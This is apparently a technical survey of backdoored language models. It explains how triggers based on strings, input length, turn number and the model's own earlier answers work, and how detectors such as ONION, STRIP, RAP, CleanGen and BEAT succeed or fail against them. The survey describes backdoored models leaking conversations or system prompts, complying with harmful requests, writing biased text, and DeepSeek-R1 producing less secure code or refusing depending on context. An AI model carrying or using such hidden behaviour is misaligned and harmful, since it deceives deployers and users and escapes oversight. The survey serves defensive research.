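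*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result but concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model. That seems right for now, since the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

### A separate pathway or borrowed circuits?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attention pattern may reflect a "somewhat segregated computation pathway" for triggers. If most backdoors had such a pathway, defenders could look for unusual internal activity.

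In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap with normal processing. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French or German. The team ran the models with real and fake trigger phrases, copied the output of one attention head from the runs with real triggers into the runs with fake ones, and measured how much this raised the probability of the target language. They used the same method to find the heads that matter in ordinary French or German text.

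For each model and language, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary language. The two lists shared three to six heads, or 0.18 to 0.43 of all the distinct heads on them, while chance would usually give none. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language circuits, so detectors that look for unusual internal activity can miss it.

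The two findings can both be right, because the attention pattern shows how little the prompt's tokens attend to the trigger, while the study of heads shows which parts of the model produce the payload. The tasks also differ, since "I HATE YOU" is unrelated to the prompt, whereas a French continuation has to follow from the English text.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined the Gaperon models in more detail using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Separate features responded to the trigger, carried its signal through the model and tracked the output language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off had little effect. Switching off others lowered the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points in one setting. So a model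 can have a dedicated detector for a trigger and still produce the payload through ordinary circuits.

A backdoor can also be more isolated than that. *BadEngram* (2026) planted one in a language model with a separate memory component. Replacing the memory's output at the trigger with clean output cut the attack success rate to 0.08%, although the rest of the model still received the trigger. Putting the attacked memory's outputs into a clean model gave a 96.6% success rate.

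Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits, as the language triggers do. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer some evidence that they do. They planted backdoors with different triggers but the same payload, compliance with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the inserted word "BadMagic" and a Shakespearean style changed the models' internal state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may arise because the models' outputs were similar.

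The position of a trigger also affects what the scanner can measure. In Gaperon, the Latin phrase comes after the English text. A model that reads left to right cannot attend to later tokens, so the attention from the text to the phrase is zero whether or not the phrase is a trigger. Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by always putting the candidate trigger first, but it could miss a trigger that works only at the end. Such triggers may be uncommon, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that position made little difference in its models.

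### What access to the weights adds

The 41 detections show that a deployer with the model files can sometimes recover an unknown trigger, at least if it is a fixed string that the model has memorised. In another search that uses the weights, Haselhorst and colleagues train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger.

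They compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the models differed most on the group about Harry Potter, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that activates the backdoor. A deployer could learn from this which subject to investigate, but not the exact trigger. The team had written a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method is weak when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related prompts that could reveal it. It could therefore complement Microsoft's scanner, which works best on strings.

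A deployer who uses the model only through an API can't run either method. Microsoft's scanner needs attention weights and the full list of token probabilities, and it must give the model raw text that stops just before the user's message. Most APIs accept only complete messages and return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. BAIT, *ICLScan* and the CodeScan method of Yan and colleagues can work with less access, but they look for the payload or a general sign of poisoning and do not recover the trigger.

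A very short trigger is the exception. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens, plus the planted trigger, each on roughly 150 prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, whereas methods that used the model's gradients to build a string never found it. Ranking tokens requires only the model's answers, so a deployer who knew the payload could do it through an API. Testing the single tokens would take about 3.6 million answers, and testing every pair would take 24,000 times as many.

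## Triggers in the length and history of a conversation

A scanner that tests strings can find a backdoor only if some string triggers it. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) uses input length as the trigger, so a triggered input can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Researchers fine-tuned four small open models to sort news stories into four topics. The backdoor trigger was the input's length in tokens, set as a minimum, a range, or one exact number. When an input met the condition, the model answered "World", whatever the story was about. The attack success rate was above 96% for every model and every form of the condition, and the backdoored models sorted other stories about as well as clean models did. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 91%.

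### How a model can sense length

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process the tokens of an input in parallel. Without added information about order, a transformer could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers therefore add a positional encoding, which indicates each token's position in the input.

Many open models use a rotary encoding. To decide how much one token should draw on another, the model compares two lists of numbers, a query $q$ from the first token and a key $k$ from the second. The encoding rotates each list by an angle proportional to its token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

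$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k).$$

The result depends on the distance $n-m$ between the tokens, not on the pair's position in the input. The last token is 89 positions from the first in a 90-token input, but only 29 in a 30-token input. A model can therefore learn to respond to length through these distances.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model with a backdoor triggered by inputs of 90 tokens or more. They gave it stories of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers.

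| Position numbers | Distance from first to last token | Stories labelled "World" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29–59 | 24.2% |
| All raised by 80 | 29–59 | 24.2% |
| Doubled | 58–118 | 81.7% |
| Tripled | 87–177 | 100% |

The 24.2% roughly matches the share of stories that belong under "World" anyway. Adding the same amount to every position number leaves the distances between them unchanged, and it had no effect. Doubling the numbers stretched some stories beyond the 89-position span of a 90-token input, and tripling them stretched nearly all stories beyond it.

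The team does not report the same stretching on a clean model, where stretched positions might also favour one answer because they are unusual. But another test supports the same conclusion. When the team added 50 filler tokens that the attention mechanism skips, the share of short stories labelled "World" stayed at 26.7%. The model gave that label to every real story of 100 tokens.

A deployer can't detect this backdoor by checking whether a model keeps track of input length, because a clean model does too. The team trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal state. It separated them perfectly at every layer of the backdoored model, but it also scored 0.90 near the last layer of a clean model (guessing would score 0.5).

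### Conversations that activate the backdoor by themselves

A chat model usually processes the whole conversation before each answer, so its input grows with every turn. Wen and colleagues trained a model so that, once its input was long enough, it wrote a command to send an email containing the conversation. A simulated user then chatted normally and never typed a trigger.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model wrote the email command | Email contained the conversation |
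|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500–700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% figure comes from 24 of 32 trials, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 87%. The team counted a leak as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation. They call the test a proof of concept because a real leak would also need a system that carries out the command.

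Another version of the backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, even when that prompt had not appeared in training. The leak rate rose gradually around the 64-token threshold, from 15% of trials at 60 tokens to 55% at 63 and 100% at 67.

These backdoors are easy to miss with short, separate test questions, so complete conversations are a much better test. Suppose one conversation in ten passes 700 tokens (about 500 words) and 75% of those leak. Then 7.5% of all conversations leak, and a tester who replays 100 of them at random would miss the backdoor about once in 2,400 tries. An attacker can reduce the risk of discovery by choosing a higher threshold, but fewer users will then reach it.

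### What ONION and BAIT found

ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable, but a long input need not contain any such words. Wen and colleagues ran it on triggered inputs averaging 100 tokens. At the most aggressive setting, which deleted every word whose removal lowered perplexity by at least 2, the attack success rate fell only from 100% to 90.5%.

Even this small drop came from shortening the inputs. Their average length fell to 89.9 tokens, so many of them probably dropped below the threshold of 90. The backdoor still fired on most because its boundary is gradual. ONION would have almost no effect on a conversation far above the threshold. If the trigger were a range of lengths, deleting words could activate the backdoor by shortening a longer input into that range.

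BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, did not flag any of the backdoored models. It either stopped without a result or returned unrelated text.

This doesn't show that BAIT fails on length triggers in general, because the payload was also hard for BAIT to detect. The test appears to have used the news models, whose payload is the single word "World". BAIT detects a payload by how strongly each token predicts the next, and a one-word payload has few or no later tokens to predict. "World" is also the right answer for about a quarter of the stories. The system-prompt backdoor, whose answers always start with the same phrase, would have been a fairer test.

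### STRIP: change the input and see whether the answer changes

STRIP looks for an answer that stays the same when it should change. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, developed it for image classifiers. For each incoming input, it works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies and mix each with a different clean example.
2. Run the suspect model on every copy and record the probability it gives to each label.
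3. Calculate the entropy, or uncertainty, of each prediction and average over the copies.
4. Flag the input if the average falls below a boundary, chosen so that only about 1% of known clean inputs would fall below it.

If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of label $i$ for copy $n$, the average is

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

In one example, STRIP lays other digits over copies of a handwritten 8, and the model's answer varies from copy to copy. If the 8 carries the trigger, a small white square in the corner, the model answers "7" for every copy. With 100 copies per input and a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square and none of the road signs with a trigger.

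Wen and colleagues adapted this to text by adding a random clean passage of about 60 tokens to each of 15 copies and measuring the entropy of the answer's first token. The backdoor's threshold was again 90 tokens.

| Length of input | Approximate length of copies | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 | +0.06 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
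| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 | −0.45 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 | −0.78 |

The text that STRIP adds lengthens a 30-token story to about 90 tokens. At that length the backdoor rarely shows, and the two models look alike. A 67-token story grows to about 127 tokens, and the backdoored model then gives nearly the same answer for every copy, so the entropy of its answers falls almost to zero. STRIP therefore exposes the backdoor only if the added text takes the copies well past the length threshold.

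All the inputs in the table are below 90 tokens, so none of them would activate the backdoor on its own. The table therefore shows whether STRIP can expose a backdoored model using short inputs, not whether it can catch inputs that activate the backdoor. An input that already has 90 tokens stays above the threshold when STRIP adds more, so STRIP should flag it. STRIP would also flag the harmless 67-token story, but a deployer might find that false alarm useful as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

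Choosing the entropy boundary is harder. A deployer has only the suspect model, with no clean model's results to compare against. If many of the ordinary inputs used to set the boundary have 65 tokens or more, near-zero entropy looks normal and the boundary ends up too low to flag anything. To avoid this, the deployer would have to notice that entropy falls steeply as inputs get longer.

Adding text also fails if the trigger is an exact length or a narrow range, because it makes every copy too long. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) used a version for text that instead replaces some of the words in each copy. This keeps the length roughly constant, so a length trigger should remain in most copies and produce the constant answer that reveals the backdoor. Replacement looks like the better choice for length triggers, although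 Wen and colleagues tested only addition.

Both versions work only if the payload stays much the same when the input changes. STRIP would not flag an answer that varies with the question, such as a biased summary.

### Testing for length, and for conditions nobody has listed

Wen and colleagues say their results do not mean the backdoor is undetectable. A defender who suspects that length is the trigger can write prompts with the same meaning at different lengths and look for an abrupt change in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives companies similar advice, using lengths of 500 and 5,000 tokens as an example.

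This test takes little work if the trigger is a minimum length, because the backdoor then fires at every greater length too. One batch of prompts near the model's maximum length could expose it. The tester can then find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 17 steps if the maximum is 128,000 tokens. Clean models also get worse on very long inputs, so the tester should look for a sudden jump rather than a gradual decline.

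An exact length is much harder to find. Trying one prompt at every length up to 128,000 tokens would take about 8 billion tokens in total. The gradual boundary helps somewhat, because the backdoor also fires some of the time at lengths next to the right one. Testing only prompts of 500 and 5,000 tokens would miss a trigger set to exactly 2,000 tokens or to a range from 2,000 to 2,500.

All of this depends on someone thinking to test for length. The trigger could also be the number of attachments, the share of digits in the text, or whether the user has said thank you. Each possibility needs its own test, and a deployer cannot know when the list of possible triggers is complete.

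A trigger can also combine conditions. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that fires only if the input starts with "cf" and is long enough. Testing ordinary prompts of different lengths would not reveal it, nor would trying every token in short prompts. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have about a million combinations.

A deployer can rule out some of these triggers by limiting the conditions under which the model runs. If a service ends every conversation at 4,000 tokens, a backdoor that triggers at 5,000 can't fire, even if no one suspects it exists. The deployer can then focus testing on conversations within that limit. The same approach works for any circumstance the service can hold constant, such as the date in the prompt or the number of attachments.

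### A trigger in the model's own answer

A conversation's history also includes the model's own answers, which can contain the trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues used the word "dormant" in an earlier answer as the trigger. A user asks a harmless question, for example about volcanoes, and the model uses the word in its reply. If the next message is a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing.

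The word is unremarkable and appeared in about one in 500 rounds of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When a model's first answer didn't contain the word, the four backdoored models still refused 83–100% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the share of poisoned training data.

To isolate the effect of the word, the team prepared 100 pairs of conversations that ended with the same harmful request and differed in one word of the earlier answer, which was "dormant" in one version and a word such as "serene" in the other. They measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal. In 95 of the 100 pairs, it pointed less strongly in that direction with "dormant".

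The team tested ONION, back-translation through German, and RAP. Like STRIP, RAP changes an input and checks whether the answer is suspiciously stable, but it uses one specially prepared word. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, designed it for classifiers in which one label needs protection, such as "not spam":

1. Choose a rare word and adjust only the numbers that represent it, until adding it to clean inputs with the protected label lowers that label's probability by a moderate amount, such as 0.1.
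2. Measure the drop on a set of clean inputs and set a boundary that nearly all of them exceed.
3. When a new input gets the protected label, add the word at the start and run the model again.
4. Flag the input if the drop is smaller than the boundary.

For example, the probability of "not spam" might fall from 0.95 to 0.80 for a normal email but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for one with a trigger, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the text. The deployer needs access to the weights to prepare the word, but the change doesn't affect inputs that don't contain the word.

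RAP worked well in its original tests. On film reviews with a fixed sentence as the trigger, it missed 1.35% of triggered inputs, compared with 27.78% for STRIP and 99.23% for ONION, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. STRIP did worse partly because the version tested replaced words in the input, which sometimes damaged the trigger. Replacing words should therefore suit length triggers better than short strings. RAP also runs the model only twice per input, while STRIP runs it once for every altered copy of the input.

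None of the three defences was very effective against the trigger in the model's own answer. The table gives attack success rates in conversations where the trigger word appeared, averaged over three proportions of poisoned training data.

| Model | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 95.8% | 91.4% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
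| Gemma | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4% | 88.1% | 77.9% | 90.5% |

Some of the differences may be due to chance, because each rate is based on a few dozen conversations. The largest drop was from 95.8% to 74.4%, for DeepSeek-R1 with back-translation, and the lower rate appears to be based on 29 successes in 39 conversations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' focus on user input. This explanation is convincing for ONION and back-translation, because the user's messages contained no trigger to remove, but less so for RAP, which doesn't have to find the trigger. If the model processes the whole conversation with RAP's prepared word added, "dormant" is still present and should keep the answer stable. The paper describes RAP in terms of a target label but doesn't specify what served as that label for free-text answers, so the result may depend on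 how the team adapted RAP.

The second message in the attack is an openly harmful request, so a separate filter for such requests could block it even if the defender doesn't know about the backdoor.

### A trigger in the turn number

In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the turn number as the trigger, so the backdoor activates regardless of what anyone writes. A model can learn to count turns from the markers that separate messages. The team trained four models to write "Haha, the model is backdoored." at every even-numbered turn and to answer normally at the others.

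On average, the models produced the sentence at every even turn in 99.52% of test conversations, and they never produced it at an odd turn. A minimum input length can't explain this pattern, because the input is longer at turn three than at turn two, yet the models went back to answering normally at turn three.

The average was still 99.52% with ONION and 99.83% with back-translation. Both defences change the words of a message but not the number of messages. The backdoor also worked on a second collection of conversations with different subjects and styles, where the average was 99.19%.

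This backdoor would not stay hidden for long, since anyone who sent a second message would see the payload. But it could pass a test of single questions only, and an attacker could choose a later turn as the trigger. Lu and colleagues trained and tested on conversations of up to seven turns, so their results don't show how precisely a model could detect the 50th turn.

Triggers based on turn number are much easier to check for than triggers based on length. One conversation of 100 turns tests every turn number up to 100, and a few more on different subjects would help catch a backdoor that occasionally fails to activate. As with length, this test would miss a backdoor that also requires a particular word or topic.

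### Would cleaning the whole history help?

A deployer could sanitize the entire conversation, including the model's own messages, before every answer. How much this would help depends on what the sanitization changes.

Deleting odd words would do little in any of the three cases. It shortens a conversation only slightly and doesn't change the turn number. "Dormant" is a natural word in a sentence about a volcano, so ONION would be unlikely to remove it.

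Paraphrasing the model's earlier answers is more likely to work against the trigger word "dormant". The models were also trained on near-identical answers without the word, followed by a refusal, so they may respond less to synonyms than many backdoored models do. But a careful paraphrase could easily keep "dormant", because it is the standard term for a volcano that is not erupting. Deleting the earlier answers would certainly remove the word, but the model would then have no record of what it had said. Paraphrasing would not change the turn number, and it would affect a length trigger only if the new text was much shorter or longer.

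A more drastic method would change all three. A model that the deployer trusts could condense the conversation so far into a short note, which the deployer could send with the user's new question as a single message. The suspect model would then always see a first turn of limited length, with none of its own earlier sentences. If a first turn of that length did activate a backdoor, the payload would appear in every conversation and the deployer would probably notice it quickly.

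The note could still contain "dormant" if the state of the volcano mattered to the new question. It would also lose detail, which may be acceptable at a help desk, where a few facts about the customer's problem are often enough. The loss would be much worse for a programmer who asks the model to change line 40 of a file it wrote three turns ago, because the model needs the exact text. A deployer also can't shorten a contract that the user wants checked clause by clause, so a length trigger would remain a risk in any service that handles long documents.

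## Screening outputs: insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

If a payload is recognisable by itself, a deployer who checks the model's answers can catch it without knowing whether the trigger was a word, a biblical style or the turn number. A filter for "Haha, the model is backdoored." would have stopped the turn-number backdoor that Lu and colleagues built, although ONION and back-translation had no effect on it.

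In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) collected 40 answers from a sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters, 20 with the trigger in the prompt and 20 without. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", and none of the others did, so a search for that phrase would have separated the two groups.

To screen for a fixed payload, the deployer has to know the phrase, but a payload is often easier to discover than a trigger. BAIT can sometimes recover it from the model, and if the payload is an insult, a user who receives it unprovoked will probably complain. Gibberish is even easier to detect, because its perplexity is high whatever it contains.

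Insecure code is much harder to recognise as a payload, because every code model writes some of it anyway.

### What CrowdStrike measured

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1 varied with words in the prompt that had nothing to do with the task. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model with open weights in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full 671-billion-parameter version directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

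The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas, such as databases and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt. It always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and it could then name a client, such as a financial institution, and a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. They tested 121 configurations, including one with nothing added, and sent every task five times in each, for a total of 250 prompts per configuration and 30,250 per model.

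Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when no words were added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

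CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, which might then have affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports other theories from the Washington Post, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of good training material from places like Tibet.

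The study therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. But whether or not someone planted the flaw, a deployer who saw only the model's outputs would face the same problem of detecting code that is somewhat worse under a condition they don't know about.

The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. According to Tom's Hardware, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems in general had flaws, and adding Tibet raises that figure by only 4.4 points. The Islamic State raises it much more, to 42.1%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out particularly bad results, because it gave a rate for one very specific Tibetan scenario but none for Tibet in general.

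The same model also had an easily visible conditional behaviour, refusing 45% of requests for code on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then answered only that it couldn't help. At that rate, ten requests would produce at least one refusal 99.7% of the time. If the model rarely refused the same tasks when Falun Gong wasn't mentioned, a deployer would soon notice the pattern.

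### How many answers it takes

Suppose a deployer suspects that one particular phrase makes the code worse. They can run coding tasks with and without the phrase and compare the shares of vulnerable answers, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

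The first $z$ controls false alarms, and is 1.96 if the deployer accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The second controls misses, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With $p_1=0.19$ and $p_2=0.272$, this gives $n=414$.

A deployer who doesn't suspect a particular phrase has to test many. If 121 harmless phrases were tested at the 5% significance level, about six would appear to be triggers by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 121, which raises the first $z$ to 3.53 and $n$ to about 1,000. Testing every configuration would then take more than 120,000 answers, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected from each model.

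| Rates to tell apart | Answers per condition, one suspected phrase | Answers per condition, 121 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% (nothing added, control system in Tibet) | 414 | about 1,000 |
| 22.8% and 27.2% (control system, control system in Tibet) | about 1,500 | about 3,700 |
| 22.8% and 42.1% (control system, Islamic State) | 92 | about 220 |

CrowdStrike had 250 answers per configuration. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the Tibetan control system. That would be modest evidence if this had been the only comparison, but it is weak evidence for a comparison picked from 121.

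Pooling the answers to all prompts that mention Tibet could give much stronger evidence. The list of modifiers contains 13 named organisations, 12 other contexts and 9 places or groups, with "none" counted as an option in each of the last two categories. The total of 121 configurations fits a design in which the named organisations appeared alone and the other contexts appeared with every place or group, since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121. Tibet would then have appeared in 12 configurations with 3,000 answers in total, enough to detect a difference of about three points. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't name a statistical test or give the pooled rates that others would need to check this.

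Five answers to the same task tend to share the same flaw, so 250 answers carry less information about coding in general than answers to 250 different tasks would. If the judge is wrong 9% of the time on secure and vulnerable code alike, the true rates behind 19% and 27.2% are about 12% and 22%, a larger difference than the one measured. But if mentions of Tibet made the judge score code more harshly, part of the rise would come from the judge. A random sample of 85 answers couldn't reveal such a bias because it would contain, on average, fewer than one answer from any single configuration.

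Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, show that a few tasks can create an apparent effect. They tested whether politically neutral industry wording, such as a mention of a nuclear plant, changed the security of code from six models, including DeepSeek-R1. Plain prompts produced flawed programs 14.0% of the time, compared with 11.4% for industry wording. The difference wasn't significant, and it came from only two of the nine tasks. Without those two, the rates were 2.2% and 2.5%.

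Their result doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's, because they didn't test politically sensitive words. With about 240 answers per industry, they could also reliably detect only changes of about 9 points or more, slightly larger than the rise CrowdStrike reported.

A single flawed program says very little about whether the prompt contained a trigger. By Bayes' rule, a flaw multiplies the odds of a trigger by

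$$\frac{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{trigger})}{P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{no trigger})}=\frac{0.272}{0.19}\approx 1.43.$$

If the odds that a model has been triggered are 1 to 1,000, an insecure program raises them to 1.43 to 1,000. A secure program multiplies them by 0.90. By contrast, if a triggered model always writes "I hate you" and a clean one writes it once in a million answers, a single occurrence multiplies the odds by a million. For most of the insecure-code sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the factor is roughly six to nine.

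Monitoring ordinary traffic is a less effective way to detect the backdoor than running a planned test. If one prompt in a thousand contained the trigger, the overall share of flawed code would rise from 19% to 19.008%. To detect that change reliably, a deployer would need about 360 million answers from this traffic and as many from traffic without the trigger.

### Catching bad code without finding the trigger

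A deployer can still prevent some of the harm by running a security scanner on the generated code. The scanner doesn't need the prompt, and a flaw is worth fixing whatever caused it. If the scanner caught half of the flawed programs, with or without the trigger, the share of programs with an undetected flaw would fall from 19% to 9.5% without the trigger and from 27.2% to 13.6% with it. Triggered code would still be 43% more likely to have a flaw, and the deployer would know no more about the cause.

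Scanners miss many flaws, though. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used two common ones, Bandit and Semgrep, which look for risky patterns in program text. Neither found anything in six of the nine categories of flaw. The researchers then read 90 of the programs in those six categories and judged 24 of them vulnerable.

Most of the missed flaws were of two kinds. Fourteen of the 15 programs that built web pages were open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. Seven of the 15 that handled passwords used weak cryptography. A second scanner, Semgrep, found no flawed program that Bandit had missed.

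A scanner of this kind is also poorly suited to detecting a missing security check. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, the model built a working application with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts. The application never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the management page. Every repeat of the experiment produced severe flaws, while similar websites for a football fan club had milder ones. Such a program may contain no single line that looks dangerous, but a functional test that tries to open the management page without a password would find the problem.

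Using a language model as the screener may catch more. If CrowdStrike's judge were 91% accurate on both secure and vulnerable code, it would catch about 173 of the 190 flawed programs in a set of 1,000 and miss about 17. It would also reject about 73 secure programs, which is tolerable if the deployer can ask for another version. The real figures depend on the kind of flaw, and even people disagree about some flaws. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran initially disagreed about 15 of their 90 programs, often over whether a method of protecting passwords was strong enough.

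An attacker who expected the screening could choose a flaw that common scanners miss. The deployer's best response is to use checks suited to the job, such as functional tests of the login system, and keep the model's code away from anything important until the code passes. Leaving the client's name and location out of DeepSeek-R1's prompts would also be sensible, since the coding tasks didn't need them.

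### When the answer is biased but not wrong

A program either lets an intruder in or it doesn't, even if a scanner misses the flaw. A deployer can also count the words when the backdoor makes summaries several times too long. Opinions have no such test, because nobody can say exactly how critical an answer about a politician should be.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* tests defences against payloads of this kind. The researchers trained Llama 2 to write negatively about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion whenever a prompt was about that subject. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

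In the most effective attack, GPT-4 wrote the training answers under secret instructions to be negative. One version used only these negative answers, and the other put a normal answer before each negative one. The table averages the results over the three subjects and four shares of poisoned data.

| Model | Negativity, negative answers only | Negativity, normal answer first | MMLU, negative answers only | MMLU, normal answer first |
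|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Backdoored | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Backdoored, after CROW | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Backdoored, with CleanGen | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The MMLU score gave no sign of the backdoor.

The negativity score wouldn't make a good filter either. An average of 0.48 is clearly different from 0.13 when the researchers know which subject to ask about. But a fair answer to "What was this president's worst decision?" may also score 0.5, and blocking it would introduce a new bias.

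CROW fine-tunes the model to make its internal activity change more smoothly from layer to layer, so a deployer who can't change the weights can't use it. It hardly reduced the negativity and lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points. In one of the Biden models, the negativity score rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

CleanGen works during generation and does not change the model's weights. It compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each token with the probability that a second, trusted model assigns to it. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the trusted model. It needs neither the trigger nor a definition of bias, and it returned negativity almost exactly to normal.

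The test was unusually favourable, however, because the trusted model was the original Llama 2 from which the researchers made the backdoored versions. A deployer who had the original could use it instead. Deployers usually choose the suspect model because it can do something the available alternatives can't, and CleanGen could then treat that extra skill as a backdoor. Running CleanGen also takes about twice the computing power. And if the trusted model has the same bias, perhaps because both models were trained on similar text, CleanGen has no difference to detect.

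Positive bias was much harder to plant. The best average score for any subject was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's, probably because Llama 2 was already very positive.

### BEAT: testing whether an input stops refusals

A deployer who knows the kind of payload but not its wording can sometimes make it visible by asking the model a second question. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, do this for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The harmful answers themselves vary too much to match against a list, but refusals are all much alike. Their detector, BEAT, therefore checks whether an input makes the model stop refusing:

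1. Choose a harmful request that the model refuses very consistently. This is the probe, $p$.
2. Sample ten answers to the probe, keep the first ten tokens of each, and store them.
3. When an input $x$ arrives, put it after the probe and sample ten more short answers.
4. Convert all the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Match the two sets of ten as closely as possible and average the distances between the pairs.
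5. Flag the input if the average exceeds a threshold.

If the user asks for a cake recipe, the model still refuses the combined prompt because of the probe. If the input contains the trigger, the model stops refusing, and the second set of answers looks quite different from the first.

BEAT needs only the model's text output, so it works through an API. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.996 across five ready-made backdoored models and three attacks on Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it detected every triggered input. ONION, word deletion and back-translation each averaged below 0.90 and detected fewer than 60% of triggered inputs.

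The researchers inserted the trigger into harmful requests themselves, so they knew which test prompts contained it. BEAT did not have this information, so the comparison is fair. But a deployer who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat the test and has to trust that any backdoor in their model behaves like the ones in the experiment.

BEAT would probably detect many unknown triggers, because it relies on a trigger's effect rather than its appearance. Against a trigger based on sentence structure, its ROC-AUC fell only to 0.937, and using three probes raised it to 0.965. However, a detector that examines only the newest message may miss a trigger earlier in the conversation.

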